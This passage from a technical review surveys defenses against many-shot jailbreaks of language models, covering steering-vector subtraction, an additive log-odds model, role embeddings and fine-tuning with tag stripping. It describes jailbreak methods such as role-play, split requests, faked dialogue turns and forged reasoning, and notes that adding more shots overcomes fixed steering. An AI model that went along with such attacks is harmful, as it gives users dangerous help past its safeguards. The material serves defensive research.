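A defender could also disable the attention heads that carry function vectors, which can interfere with the signal even while the examples remain in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measured the effect of doing this on 19 language tasks and concluded that these heads drive in-context learning. But Todd and colleagues had picked out such heads because they matter across many tasks, so disabling them would presumably damage harmless learning too.

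### Subtracting jailbreak vectors

The most thorough test of subtraction as a defense is in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), which uses vectors from jailbreaks instead of demonstrations. The paper collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play an amoral character or to answer in a poem. Others hide the request among harmless ones, split it into pieces, or append a nonsense string optimized by an algorithm.

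They computed the vector for each jailbreak type in the usual way, by averaging the activations at the last token of the instruction over 282 requests with the jailbreak and subtracting the average for the same requests without it. They did this only for jailbreaks that worked, since a failed jailbreak has no effect to extract. They then scaled the vectors to the same length and subtracted one at a time from the activations of every token at a single middle layer.

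They tested each vector on attacks that had already succeeded, usually 20 of each type, so the success rate without steering is 100%. The table gives the average success rate after subtraction, from the best vector to the worst, with a random vector of the same length for comparison. The last column is the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Random vector | MMLU loss (points) |
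|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | up to 2.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | up to 2.8 |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | up to 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–1% | 61% | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 80% | up to 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–5% | 85% | up to 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9–18% | 57% | up to 5 |

These reductions are large, and they transfer widely. The vector from the nonsense strings stopped every tested attack on both Vicuna models and Qwen, although the other types of jailbreak look nothing like those strings. *Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024), an earlier summary of the work, notes that the vectors form clusters, such as fictional settings and style manipulation, and that a vector from one cluster still helps against the others. But the transfer isn't complete. On Vicuna 13B, the vector from a jailbreak that asks for a titled Wikipedia article left 35% of the role-play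 attacks working, and the worst pairing on MPT left 55% of attacks working.

The random vector stopped between 15% and 43% of the attacks, so part of the effect is just disruption. In one case on Vicuna 13B, it cut attack success to 0% because the model wrote only a line break. The jailbreak vectors usually produced a proper refusal, but they also did damage. One steered answer was a string of sentences beginning "It is illegal to", and Qwen, where the attacks almost disappeared, lost by far the most on MMLU. Ball and colleagues used one strength and one layer throughout and expect that tuning would reduce the damage. They ran MMLU with a single example in the prompt, so the test is weak evidence about learning from long contexts.

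On most of these models, subtracting one vector seems to undo such different attacks largely by restoring the model's representation of the request as harmful. The team computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, and on most models the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from it. When the team removed the component along that direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test, the average attack success rate after subtraction rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B. The rate barely changed on MPT.

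The same vectors might help against many-shot attacks if hundreds of compliant answers also keep the model from detecting that the final question is harmful. They would do little if the model still detects the harm and follows the pattern anyway. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports that harmful demonstrations move the final question's representation away from the region associated with refusal, which favors the first possibility. It also reports that the size of this shift depends on the number of shots, so a vector of fixed length can't match it at every shot count.

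None of the 26 jailbreaks was a long series of demonstrations. The closest was a single prompt that showed the model some inappropriate requests with their responses, in a data format, and asked it to write two more. Every jailbreak vector reduced this attack's success rate to 0% on Vicuna, Qwen and MPT, but the random vector also cut it to 15% on Qwen and 5% on MPT, so the attack was easy to disrupt on those two models. Ball and colleagues say that the attack of Anil and colleagues may work through distinctly different processes, and they leave studying it to future work.

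### The missing experiment

Apparently, no one has published an experiment that extracts a task vector from harmful demonstrations and subtracts it while hundreds of those demonstrations remain in the prompt. The closest attempt is Ackerman and Panickssery's steering of Llama 3.1 8B.

A direct test would need an open-weight model on which the many-shot attack works. Researchers would build pairs of prompts at 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots. Both prompts in a pair would contain the same harmful questions, but one would have compliant answers and the other refusals of similar length. For each number of shots, researchers would average the difference in activations at the token before the final answer to get a vector. Matching the questions and lengths keeps the vector from just reflecting that the prompt is long or about weapons.

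Before subtracting anything, they should add each vector to harmful requests without demonstrations. If the model still refuses, the vector hasn't captured the attack, and a later failure to cancel it would say nothing about attention. If the model complies, they can put the demonstrations back and compare several conditions:

| Subtraction | Attention to demonstrations above the steered layer | What can restore the signal |
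|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | Allowed | Later layers and later tokens |
| Last prompt token and every answer token | Allowed | Later layers |
| Last prompt token and every answer token | Blocked | Neither |
| None | Blocked | (control) |
| Random vector, every answer token | Allowed | (control) |

If the second condition stopped more attacks than the first, later tokens must have been restoring the signal. If the third stopped more than the second, and more than blocking attention without any subtraction, then later layers were restoring it too. If even the third condition failed, that would mean the vector was wrong or too short. Recording the activations' component along the vector at each layer would show directly whether it grows back.

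The same runs could cover two of the four tests, growth rate and longest contexts. They could cover a third, benign in-context learning, if researchers also applied the subtraction to prompts with 4 to 256 translation examples.

The most important question is whether one vector works for attacks of every length. If a vector extracted from 16 shots also cancelled a 256-shot attack, a company could compute it once and subtract it from then on. If each length needed its own vector, the company would first have to recognize the attack and count the shots, but once it recognized the attack it could simply reject the prompt.

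## Steering against a growing number of demonstrations

Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and the steering strength together, so their results show how much steering offsets a given number of demonstrations. They found that the two effects add up on the right scale. A fixed amount of steering therefore cancels a fixed amount of evidence from the demonstrations, and an attacker can overcome it by adding more demonstrations.

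### The experiment

The team used 1,000 questions about each of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Every question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always answering "Yes".

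Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions with the persona's answers, laid out as earlier turns of a chat, followed by a new question. The team recorded the probability the model gave the persona's answer and averaged it over 100 random prompts for each setting. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

As usual, the steering vector was a difference of means, the mean activation on questions followed by the persona's answer minus the mean on the same questions followed by the opposite answer. The team tried every second layer, chose one (layer 12 of 32 in Llama), and added m times the vector there. They tested 33 values of m from −10 to 10, and a defender would use the negative values to steer away from the persona.

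### Why the two effects add

The right scale is log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a behavior with probability p. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 3 to about 95%, −3 to about 5%, and −6 to about 0.2%. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability.

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were unsure whether to be the persona or its usual self. By Bayes' rule, the new log-odds of the persona are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is under the persona than under its usual self. The starting log-odds, b, are negative for a persona that training has suppressed.

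The demonstrations are the evidence. If each counted equally, N shots would add an amount proportional to N, but later shots count for less. Following the power law that Anil and colleagues had measured, the team assumed that the n-th shot adds A·n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total is then approximately

A·1^(−α) + A·2^(−α) + … + A·N^(−α) ≈ γ·N^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α)

To model steering, the team assumed that the persona's log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights proportional to the entries of the steering vector d. Adding m·d to the activation then changes the log-odds by a·m, where a is a constant that does not depend on the original activation.

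Adding the three parts gives the whole model:

log-odds of the behavior = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

(A minus sign in one step of the published derivation is missing from the final formula. With the ordinary sigmoid, as here, a positive m makes the behavior more likely.)

Steering and the starting belief are separate terms in this formula, and neither multiplies the term with N. In their plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a nudge to the model's prior tendency and examples as evidence that accumulates. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the same distinction to compare ways of controlling what a model learns from its training rewards.

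Safety training may change the same term as steering. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related formula to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the version trained as an assistant. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but had not made the behavior harder to learn from context. In small models trained on artificial data, however, enough fine-tuning also weakened the models' knowledge of the unwanted behavior, an effect that no value of m can produce in the additive formula.

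### When the demonstrations take over

The behavior becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. If it is positive, the behavior is already the likelier one with no shots at all.

Take a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 (invented constants). The log-odds are m − 6 + √N, and the crossover is at (6 − m)² shots. Without steering, that is 36 shots. With m = −3 it is 81, and with m = −10 it is 256. The probabilities of the behavior are:

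| Shots | No steering | m = −3 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 36 | 50% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 81 | 95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 95% | 2% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The rate of the behavior ends up near 100% in every column. Steering moves the curve to the right but doesn't flatten it. At 36 shots, steering with m = −3 reduces the rate from 50% to 5%, but by 144 shots the steered rate reaches 95%.

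Reaching the crossover is also a low standard for a defense, because the model still misbehaves half the time there. Holding the behavior to 1% would require m = −14.6 at 256 shots and about −30.6 at 1,024 shots.

A given steering strength delays the attack more when α is larger, because later examples then add less evidence. Going from m = 0 to m = −3 raises the evidence the attacker needs from 6 to 9, a factor of 1.5. With α = 0.5, the attacker needs 1.5², or 2.25, times as many shots. With α = 0.75, the attacker would need 1.5⁴, or about 5, times as many.

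Within this model, steering at any fixed strength delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it at every context length, because γ·N^(1−α) grows without limit when α is below 1, while a·m stays where the developer set it. An attacker doesn't need to know about the steering vector, since adding shots works against any m.

There are two ways around this conclusion. If the contribution of each new shot fell faster than 1/n, the total evidence would level off and a strong enough push could outweigh all of it. The power law used here rules that out, but nobody has confirmed that this law holds at every length. A context window also puts a limit on N. In the example, a company whose window held only 256 shots could set m = −14.6 and keep the behavior at or below 1% throughout. It would have to apply that strength to every prompt, though, including those with no harmful examples. (A correction that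 grows with the drift, such as activation capping, is not a fixed strength, so the argument doesn't cover it.)

### How well the formula fits

For each persona and model, the team fitted the four constants to 725 averaged probabilities, one for each combination of 25 shot counts and 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out a few neighboring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

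This is a strong result for a formula with four constants, and it supports the claim that steering mainly shifts the curve. The same γ and α served for every strength, so steering can't have changed the growth rate by much on these tasks. But a correlation can stay high when predictions are too high or too low by a steady amount, and many of the measured values were close to 100%, where almost any rising curve would do well. (The team gave those long plateaus less weight in the fitting to soften this problem.)

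The test also left out steering strengths, not context lengths. It shows that the formula can fill in an untested value of m, but not that a fit to 32 shots would predict what happens at 128, let alone at 1,000. The conclusion about very long contexts depends on that kind of extrapolation. Arora and colleagues tested such extrapolation, but only on small models trained on artificial data and without steering. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. Their Bayesian formula had a lower error than the power law (0.049 against 0.062), but it has a different shape from the one Bigelow and colleagues use, so the result is only indirect support.

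The formula predicts an average across prompts. At the crossover, some prompts will already bring out the persona strongly and others hardly at all. This matters for defense because an attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works best.

### Why the strength can't keep rising

For Llama, steering had a predictable effect between m = −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two sets. With the invented constants above, those limits would put the latest possible crossover at 81 and 56 shots, while balancing 256 shots would take m = −10. These figures are not forecasts for Llama, but the measured results had the same pattern. In prompts with many shots, the persona's answers were close to their maximum at every usable strength. This is the study's most direct evidence against a fixed vector as a defense, and it doesn't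 rely on the formula.

Outside that range, large steering strengths in either direction moved the probability of the persona's answer toward 50%, even with very long contexts. At 50% the model is answering at random, but a careless evaluator could mistake the drop from nearly 100% for partial success.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why something like this has to happen. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so when the added vector is much larger than the original activation, almost only the vector remains. The paper proves that as steering strength grows, the model's predictions approach a fixed distribution that depends on the vector but not the prompt. Steering strong enough to reach that state stops the model from following harmful demonstrations, but also from answering questions.

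Smaller strengths also degrade the model. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering in either direction raises the average prediction error, in proportion to m² when m is small. Doubling a small m therefore roughly quadruples the added error but, in the additive formula, only doubles the shift in log-odds. Error followed the same U-shaped curve around m = 0 when they tested eleven real models on a million tokens of web text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in written answers, where more strength brought out the intended trait up to a point and then noticeably reduced fluency and the model's ability to follow instructions.

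The usable range also varied across question sets for the same model. Llama tolerated larger strengths on the narcissism questions than on the other four sets, but small strengths had less effect there, and the persona took more shots to appear. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that narcissism gives the model a weaker signal, which would make both steering and demonstrations less effective. If so, a wider range doesn't necessarily give the defender more control.

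Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The team suggests that the model may not represent the persona along a straight line, that their method of building the vector may have missed the right direction, or that the model may have no distinct representation of the persona to steer. A developer would need to check that steering works on each model before relying on it.

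### Does the push stay the same size?

The additive formula assumes that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount in short and long prompts. Later experiments have tested this on harmless tasks, with mixed results.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models the results of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. They built a steering vector from the difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, then added new flips to test whether more evidence would weaken the steering's effect. When they kept applying the vector at every token, it shifted Llama 3.1 8B's log-odds by a constant amount however many new flips they added, which is consistent with the formula.

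In Qwen3.8 27B, the shift grew with the number of new flips. This would help a defender, because the same setting would push harder against longer attacks. Most of this model's layers use a running summary of the text instead of ordinary attention, which may or may not explain the growth. The test went up to only 32 new flips.

Qwen3 8B departed from the formula in another way. With the vector held in place, its response to sixteen new flips fell from 0.67 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means following the new evidence fully. Steering had interfered with the model's ability to learn from context, rather than only changing its starting belief. A defense that did this might slow an attack's growth, but it would also stop the model from learning from a user's legitimate examples.

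Li and colleagues also tried adding the vector only at the last few tokens of the original record. After sixteen new flips, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3 8B, compared with a little over 40% of the effect of real flips in the original record. A neutral passage of the same length did not reduce the vector's effect, so the drop came from the new flips rather than the added distance. In the larger Qwen model, a greater share of the effect remained for the vector than for real flips. To offset demonstrations in the two smaller models, a developer would therefore have to keep steering throughout the prompt.

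Steering also appears to weaken as the context gets longer. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its answers in quotation marks on a task that required finding a fact hidden in a long text. They added a steering vector to the queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The share of answers in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000 tokens with the same kind of steering. With a method that added a vector to the input of the attention step, the share fell less, from 89.6% to 65.8%.

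If steering against harmful demonstrations weakened like this, a fixed strength would fail at fewer shots than the formula predicts. If a fell from 1 to 0.5 in long prompts and the other invented constants stayed the same, m = −10 would have the effect of −5, and the crossover would come at 121 shots instead of 256. However, the size of the decline may be different with harmful demonstrations, because the quotation-mark task has no demonstrations that oppose the steering, and Bigelow and colleagues steered the residual stream rather than the queries.

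In the same experiment, steering the queries also made the model worse at finding a hidden fact, and the damage grew with context length. Steering lowered retrieval by only half a point at 1,000 tokens, but from 97.8% to 72.6% at 16,000. Luo and colleagues trace the damage to attention moving away from the few tokens that matter. When they removed the parts of the vector most responsible for this shift, retrieval at 16,000 tokens recovered to 88.2%, and 71.6% of the answers had quotation marks. A better vector can therefore reduce both problems, at least for formatting.

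### Vectors taken from longer prompts

Computing the vector from prompts that already contain demonstrations might improve the defense, since those prompts are closer to the attack. Bigelow and colleagues tried this with the psychopathy questions on Llama. They still took the difference between the two answers, but put varying numbers of demonstrations before the question.

The steering vector's direction changed abruptly when the team added one demonstration to the prompt, then slowly as they added more. With all vectors scaled to the same length, those computed from prompts with demonstrations had a weaker effect than the one computed without any. Adding more demonstrations recovered a little of the lost effect. The team found this counterintuitive and did not explain it.

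The scaling may account for part of the result. Before scaling, the vectors from prompts with demonstrations were considerably longer, so each unit of m would have changed the activations more. But a developer can get a longer vector by raising m, and the experiment suggests that the new direction is less efficient. The subtraction also compares two answers that follow the same demonstrations, so it removes much of the effect the demonstrations had on both. That shared effect may be what a defender wants to cancel.

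Li and colleagues tried to capture the amount of evidence more directly. They took the difference between the average activations for records of 64 flips and records of 8, and added it to the shorter records. If this direction represented how much evidence the model had seen, the short records should have become harder to overturn, but they didn't. In Llama, the long record had the weight of about 17 new flips, while the short one stayed between 3 and 5 at every steering strength tested. Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence again each time by attending to the text, rather than keeping a running count. If many-shot attacks work the same way, a developer can steer against the behavior but can't subtract a single direction that represents the number of examples.

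### From yes-or-no answers to real attacks

In the March 2026 revision of the Bigelow study, the formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98. This larger model adopted the personas after a few examples, so an attacker would need fewer shots to overcome the same amount of steering. In the invented example, doubling γ would lower the crossover from 36 shots to 9, or from 81 to about 20 with m = −3.

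The formula also fit traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, though less closely (0.87). It fit a task with three possible answers as well (0.96), in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. Llama needed many more shots to learn the swapped labels than to adopt a persona. This task is harmless in-context learning, so the result also means that a vector pointing the wrong way can delay useful learning just as it delays a harmful persona.

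The largest remaining gap is that none of these tasks requires the model to write anything harmful. Agreeing with a psychopathic statement takes one token, and a model that does so may still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. In a longer answer, the model's own first words may act as further evidence for complying, and the formula has no term for this.

Some of the formula's behavior extends to longer text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models toward traits such as "evil" and "joy" as they wrote freely, and the share of answers showing the trait mostly followed a sigmoid as steering strength rose. Their prompts contained no demonstrations, so this supports the a·m term but doesn't show whether steering adds to the evidence from a long attack.

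The contexts were also fairly short. The questions are a sentence or two long, so 128 of them probably fill several thousand tokens, while Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000. The study also built its vectors in only one way and applied them at one layer. Another method might have a wider usable range or might reduce both b and γ, which would slow the attack's growth as well as delay it.

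## An attempt to steer Llama 3.1 out of many-shot jailbreaks

Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering against the full attack, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to answer a harmful question instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Steering failed, while fine-tuning in the same study almost eliminated the attack at 48 shots. This is only narrow evidence against steering, because all their vectors represented who was speaking, not harm or refusal.

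### Telling the model who is speaking

Ackerman and Panickssery hoped to make the model treat the faked answers in the dialogue as text from a user who might be trying to trick it, rather than as its own. The model might then stop treating those answers as evidence of how it behaves.

They already had a candidate vector. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had asked Llama 3 8B whether it or someone else wrote various texts. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations on its own texts and on the other author's, across 290 pairs in which it had identified both correctly. With the best settings, 100% of the time, adding this "self-recognition" vector at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim a text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing it.

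The vector also worked when they added it only to the text the model was judging and not to its answer, which they called coloring. At the end of the paper, they proposed using the vector against many-shot jailbreaking by adding it to the tokens the model writes and subtracting it from the tokens the model reads.

The 2025 study tried three vectors:

- the self-recognition vector
- the difference between activations at the tags that open the user's and the assistant's turns
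- the difference between activations on text inside user turns and text inside assistant turns

They applied these vectors at various layers. To control the size of the change, they scaled the vector to a fixed length or to a percentage of each activation's length, or adjusted the activation until it had a chosen similarity to the vector. Where necessary, they first removed any component the activation already had along these directions.

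An interim report on the project, *Role embeddings*, which Panickssery and Ackerman published in January 2025, gives a formula for one version. For a token in the assistant's turn,

h′ = h − (h·r)r − (h·q)q + γ‖h‖r

Here h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length, r and q are unit vectors for the assistant and the user, and γ sets the strength. Suppose h = (2, 3, 6), r = (1, 0, 0), q = (0, 1, 0) and γ = 0.5, so ‖h‖ = 7. Subtracting the components along r and q leaves (0, 0, 6), and adding 3.5r gives (3.5, 0, 6). The added vector is larger for longer activations, so this method avoids one weakness of adding the same vector everywhere.

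Steering didn't help. Whichever vector, layer and scaling the researchers chose, the steering was either too weak to reduce jailbreaks or strong enough to disrupt both the attack and normal in-context processing.

We would expect that if the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. But a large vector that the model can't interpret would also disturb both, just by adding noise. Ackerman and Panickssery suspected this and tested it by training the model with the vectors in place.

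### Training the vectors into the model

They fine-tuned the model on attacks followed by good answers while coloring the tokens, so it could learn what the colors meant. Besides the original three vectors, they tried random ones. To keep these from resembling anything the model already used, they computed the 100 main directions in which its activations varied on news articles and chose user and assistant vectors at right angles to all of them. They also tried learning the vectors during training. They varied which layers they colored, from the embedding layer alone to all 32 layers, but could not reliably beat fine-tuning without vectors.

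In case the model still couldn't interpret the vectors, they first gave it puzzles that required reading them. In one puzzle, the model saw random tokens, half in the user's color and half in the assistant's, and had to list the assistant's tokens. It learned to do this perfectly. It also managed close variants, such as naming the assistant's first token, but did poorly at identifying whether the user or the assistant had written a colored text. The skill didn't carry over at all to refusing many-shot jailbreaks.

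The results in the interim report were more promising. It used the model's embeddings of "user" and "assistant" as the vectors. Without training, adding them to the matching tokens reduced the slope of the attack, but it also made proper refusals less likely. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples, coloring at nearly every layer reduced the slope more than fine-tuning alone. The coloring also flattened the curve for a harmless number-sequence task, which means the model benefited less from benign examples too.

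In the full paper, coloring no longer had an advantage over plain fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery write that it couldn't beat even the weaker fine-tuning they had before improving the training data. They don't explain why the earlier result looked better.

### What worked instead

The successful defense combined fine-tuning with input sanitization, in which the host removes from user input the special tags that mark user and assistant turns. An attacker then has to write the fake dialogue with invented labels, such as "(Assistant)".

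The training set had about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with between 8 and 65 shots, each followed by a refusal or a polite answer, and half of these used invented labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, to preserve the model's other abilities. Two AI judges then rated the answers to 100 attacks of each kind. The table shows the percentage they found appropriate at 48 shots (28 for the third harmful set), with a range where the judges differed:

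| Attack | Original model | Original, tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, tags stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 54–56 | 99 | 98 | 97–98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79 | 100 | 96 | 99–100 |
| Insults | 3–4 | 27–46 | 97–100 | 98–99 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for the improvement in the fourth column, which carried over to sets 2 and 3 even though they were not in the training data. On harmful questions, stripping the tags worked as well without training. On insults, the harder test, the original model answered politely 98% of the time with no shots, 58% with four and almost never with 48. Stripping the tags only partly restored the polite answers.

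The slopes show a similar pattern. For insults, the slope is the change in the logarithm of the insult's negative log-probability each time the number of shots doubles. Stripping the tags left it at −0.013, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.001, essentially flat. On sets 2 and 3, the fine-tuned model's slope was slightly positive, so extra shots made the harmful answer a little less likely. On set 1, it was still −0.011, so the attack kept slowly gaining strength.

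The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. In the parity task, it had to work out how to turn a string of sixteen ones and zeros into a list of "evens" and "odds" from up to 64 examples, without instructions. It did about as well as the original model. Fine-tuning also reduced wrongful refusals of harmless requests. The main drawback was in style. In long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23%, apparently because the original explained more and used more lists.

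Ackerman and Panickssery also tried computing the training loss on the faked assistant lines, which trained the model to predict them. This flattened the slopes very well, but they dropped it as too dangerous because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

### Why the slope flattened this time

Anil and colleagues found that training on the attack raised the intercept and left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their different result to their examples with invented labels. They say that without these examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set.

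Attack length may also matter. Anil and colleagues tested longer attacks than they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 shots for insults and 49 for harmful questions, then tested on up to 48. Their flat slopes show that training can stop attacks from getting stronger with more shots within the lengths it covers, but attacks might still get stronger beyond those lengths.

They estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on set 1 at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, assuming that jailbreaks begin when the harmful answer's average negative log-probability per token falls to about 1. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, which was the limit for Llama 3. Llama 3.1 can fit a 32,000-token prompt. The estimate is rough, because with the tags stripped, the original model's value was already slightly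 below 1 at 48 shots and it still answered appropriately 99% of the time.

Stripping tags may also protect larger models less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because the 8-billion-parameter model failed to interpret the invented labels. *Role embeddings* cites evidence from Anil and colleagues that, over the course of a prompt, a model's activations for made-up labels come to resemble those for the real tags. This effect would be stronger with a more capable model or a longer prompt, which would help the attacker.

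Fine-tuned models can also pass tests of this kind by using shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* found that models trained to distinguish system text from user text often relied on the task type and on how close the text was to the beginning of the prompt. The parity and insult results don't rule out such shortcuts.

### How much the failed steering proves

The authorship hypothesis also has a weakness. A model is supposed to learn from translation examples that a user supplies, and it does so even when it correctly attributes them to the user. Getting it to attribute 48 harmful answers to the user therefore might not stop it from continuing the pattern.

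A vector for harm or refusal would instead target the shift away from the refusal region that *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reported. In the same Llama model, 16 harmful demonstrations were enough to move a harmful question's activations entirely to the side of the harmless ones. Ackerman and Panickssery did not build their vectors to reverse that shift. Reversing it might not be enough either, since their original model still answered more than half the questions in set 1 appropriately at 48 shots, well after such a shift would have happened.

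The failed runs are also hard to assess because the paper gives no figures for them. It doesn't report which layers and strengths Ackerman and Panickssery tried, how much any setting reduced jailbreaks, or how badly in-context learning suffered. Some settings may have stopped some attacks without harming in-context learning too much. The paper also doesn't report whether coloring changed who the model attributed the faked turns to. If coloring didn't, the vectors failed at their first step, and the runs are weak evidence about whether authorship matters.

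A later experiment shows why that kind of check is important. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical web text inside different role tags and trained classifiers to recognize the role from the activations. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For text in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifiers assigned an 85% probability of reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when everything was tagged as the user's. Style outweighed the tags, so faked turns that sound like an assistant may register as the assistant's whatever their labels.

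In *Role confusion*, Mogford steered the same model along the reasoning direction on 16 harmful questions, each accompanied by forged reasoning in favor of answering. The attacks worked about as often as without steering. Mogford then steered along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have had a clear effect. Steering toward refusal lowered the success rate only from 75% to 62%, so the method was too weak to show whether the reasoning direction mattered. Replacing the activations for the whole forged passage cut the success rate to 25%, but a random change of the same size did equally well. A co-author of the role-confusion paper replied that their own promising steering results had not been robust.

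This experiment used 16 questions and a different attack, so it isn't a replication of Ackerman and Panickssery's result, but it had the same problem: the steering was either too weak or too disruptive. No one appears to have repeated their many-shot experiment, on Llama or on a larger model.

Speaker vectors have done better when the model learned to use them early. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, started from base models and trained a separate vector for each level of authority at every layer, beginning with instruction tuning. *Role embeddings* had recommended starting early. They tested their method on prompt injections, which hide instructions in a document the model reads. Compared with methods that mark authority only at the input, it cut the success of optimized injections by a factor of 1.6 to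 9.2. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, so its size doesn't explain why the earlier vectors failed. But those attacks contained no long series of demonstrations, and the defense requires retraining, so a host can't add it to a finished model.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, steered a finished model, Qwen3.5 4B, at every token, using either a refusal vector or vectors trained on documents that illustrate good values. Both methods kept working as the team inserted more and more text from old books before a jailbreak, while a safety instruction at the start of the prompt lost its effect and eventually did worse than no instruction. Steering also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Steering can therefore withstand length alone, but old books contain no examples of an assistant complying, and the team didn't test a many-shot attack.

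## Whether learning from context works like fine-tuning

If a context full of harmful examples changed a model in the same way as fine-tuning on those examples, a defender could find the vector to subtract by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples and recording how its activations changed. The defender could then subtract that vector from the original model's activations whenever the model read a long prompt.

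Researchers have claimed that learning from context is equivalent to fine-tuning in either a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, the model performs gradient descent as it reads. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which computes how the error on some examples depends on each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Reading 100 harmful answers would then have the same effect as training steps on them, even though the stored weights don't change. In the weak sense, context and training only move activations in similar directions, possibly through different mechanisms.

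If the strong form is true, a vector from a fine-tuned copy would closely match the attack, at least for small changes, which would help a defender. But harmful and harmless examples would also share one learning process, as Anil and colleagues suspected, so blocking learning from the harmful ones would probably damage learning from the harmless ones. If only the weak form is true, the vector might cancel part of an attack, and the developer would have to measure how much.

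### An identity that holds for any vector

*Learning without training*, a Google Research paper by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), gives the most general mathematical argument. It proves that for any context, some change to the weights of a layer's MLP has the same effect.

Let A be the vector that the attention step produces for a query when the model reads the query alone, and A + ΔA the vector it produces when the context comes first. The MLP step begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. We want a changed matrix that gives the same result without the context:

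W(A + ΔA) = (W + ΔW)A

Both sides contain WA, so the requirement is that ΔW·A = W·ΔA. This choice meets it:

ΔW = (W·ΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

Aᵀ is A written as a row, so a column times Aᵀ is a matrix. Multiplying ΔW by A gives (W·ΔA)(AᵀA)/‖A‖². AᵀA equals ‖A‖², the squared length of A, so the two cancel and leave W·ΔA.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), with A = (1, 1) and ΔA = (2, 0). Without the context, the output WA is (3, 1). With the context, the model multiplies W by A + ΔA, which is also (3, 1), and gets (5, 1), so the context has added (2, 0) to the output. To find ΔW, we multiply each entry of this added (2, 0) by the row (1, 1) and divide by ‖A‖², which is 2. This gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). W + ΔW has the rows (2, 3) and (0, 1), and multiplying it by A gives (5, 1), the same output as with the context.

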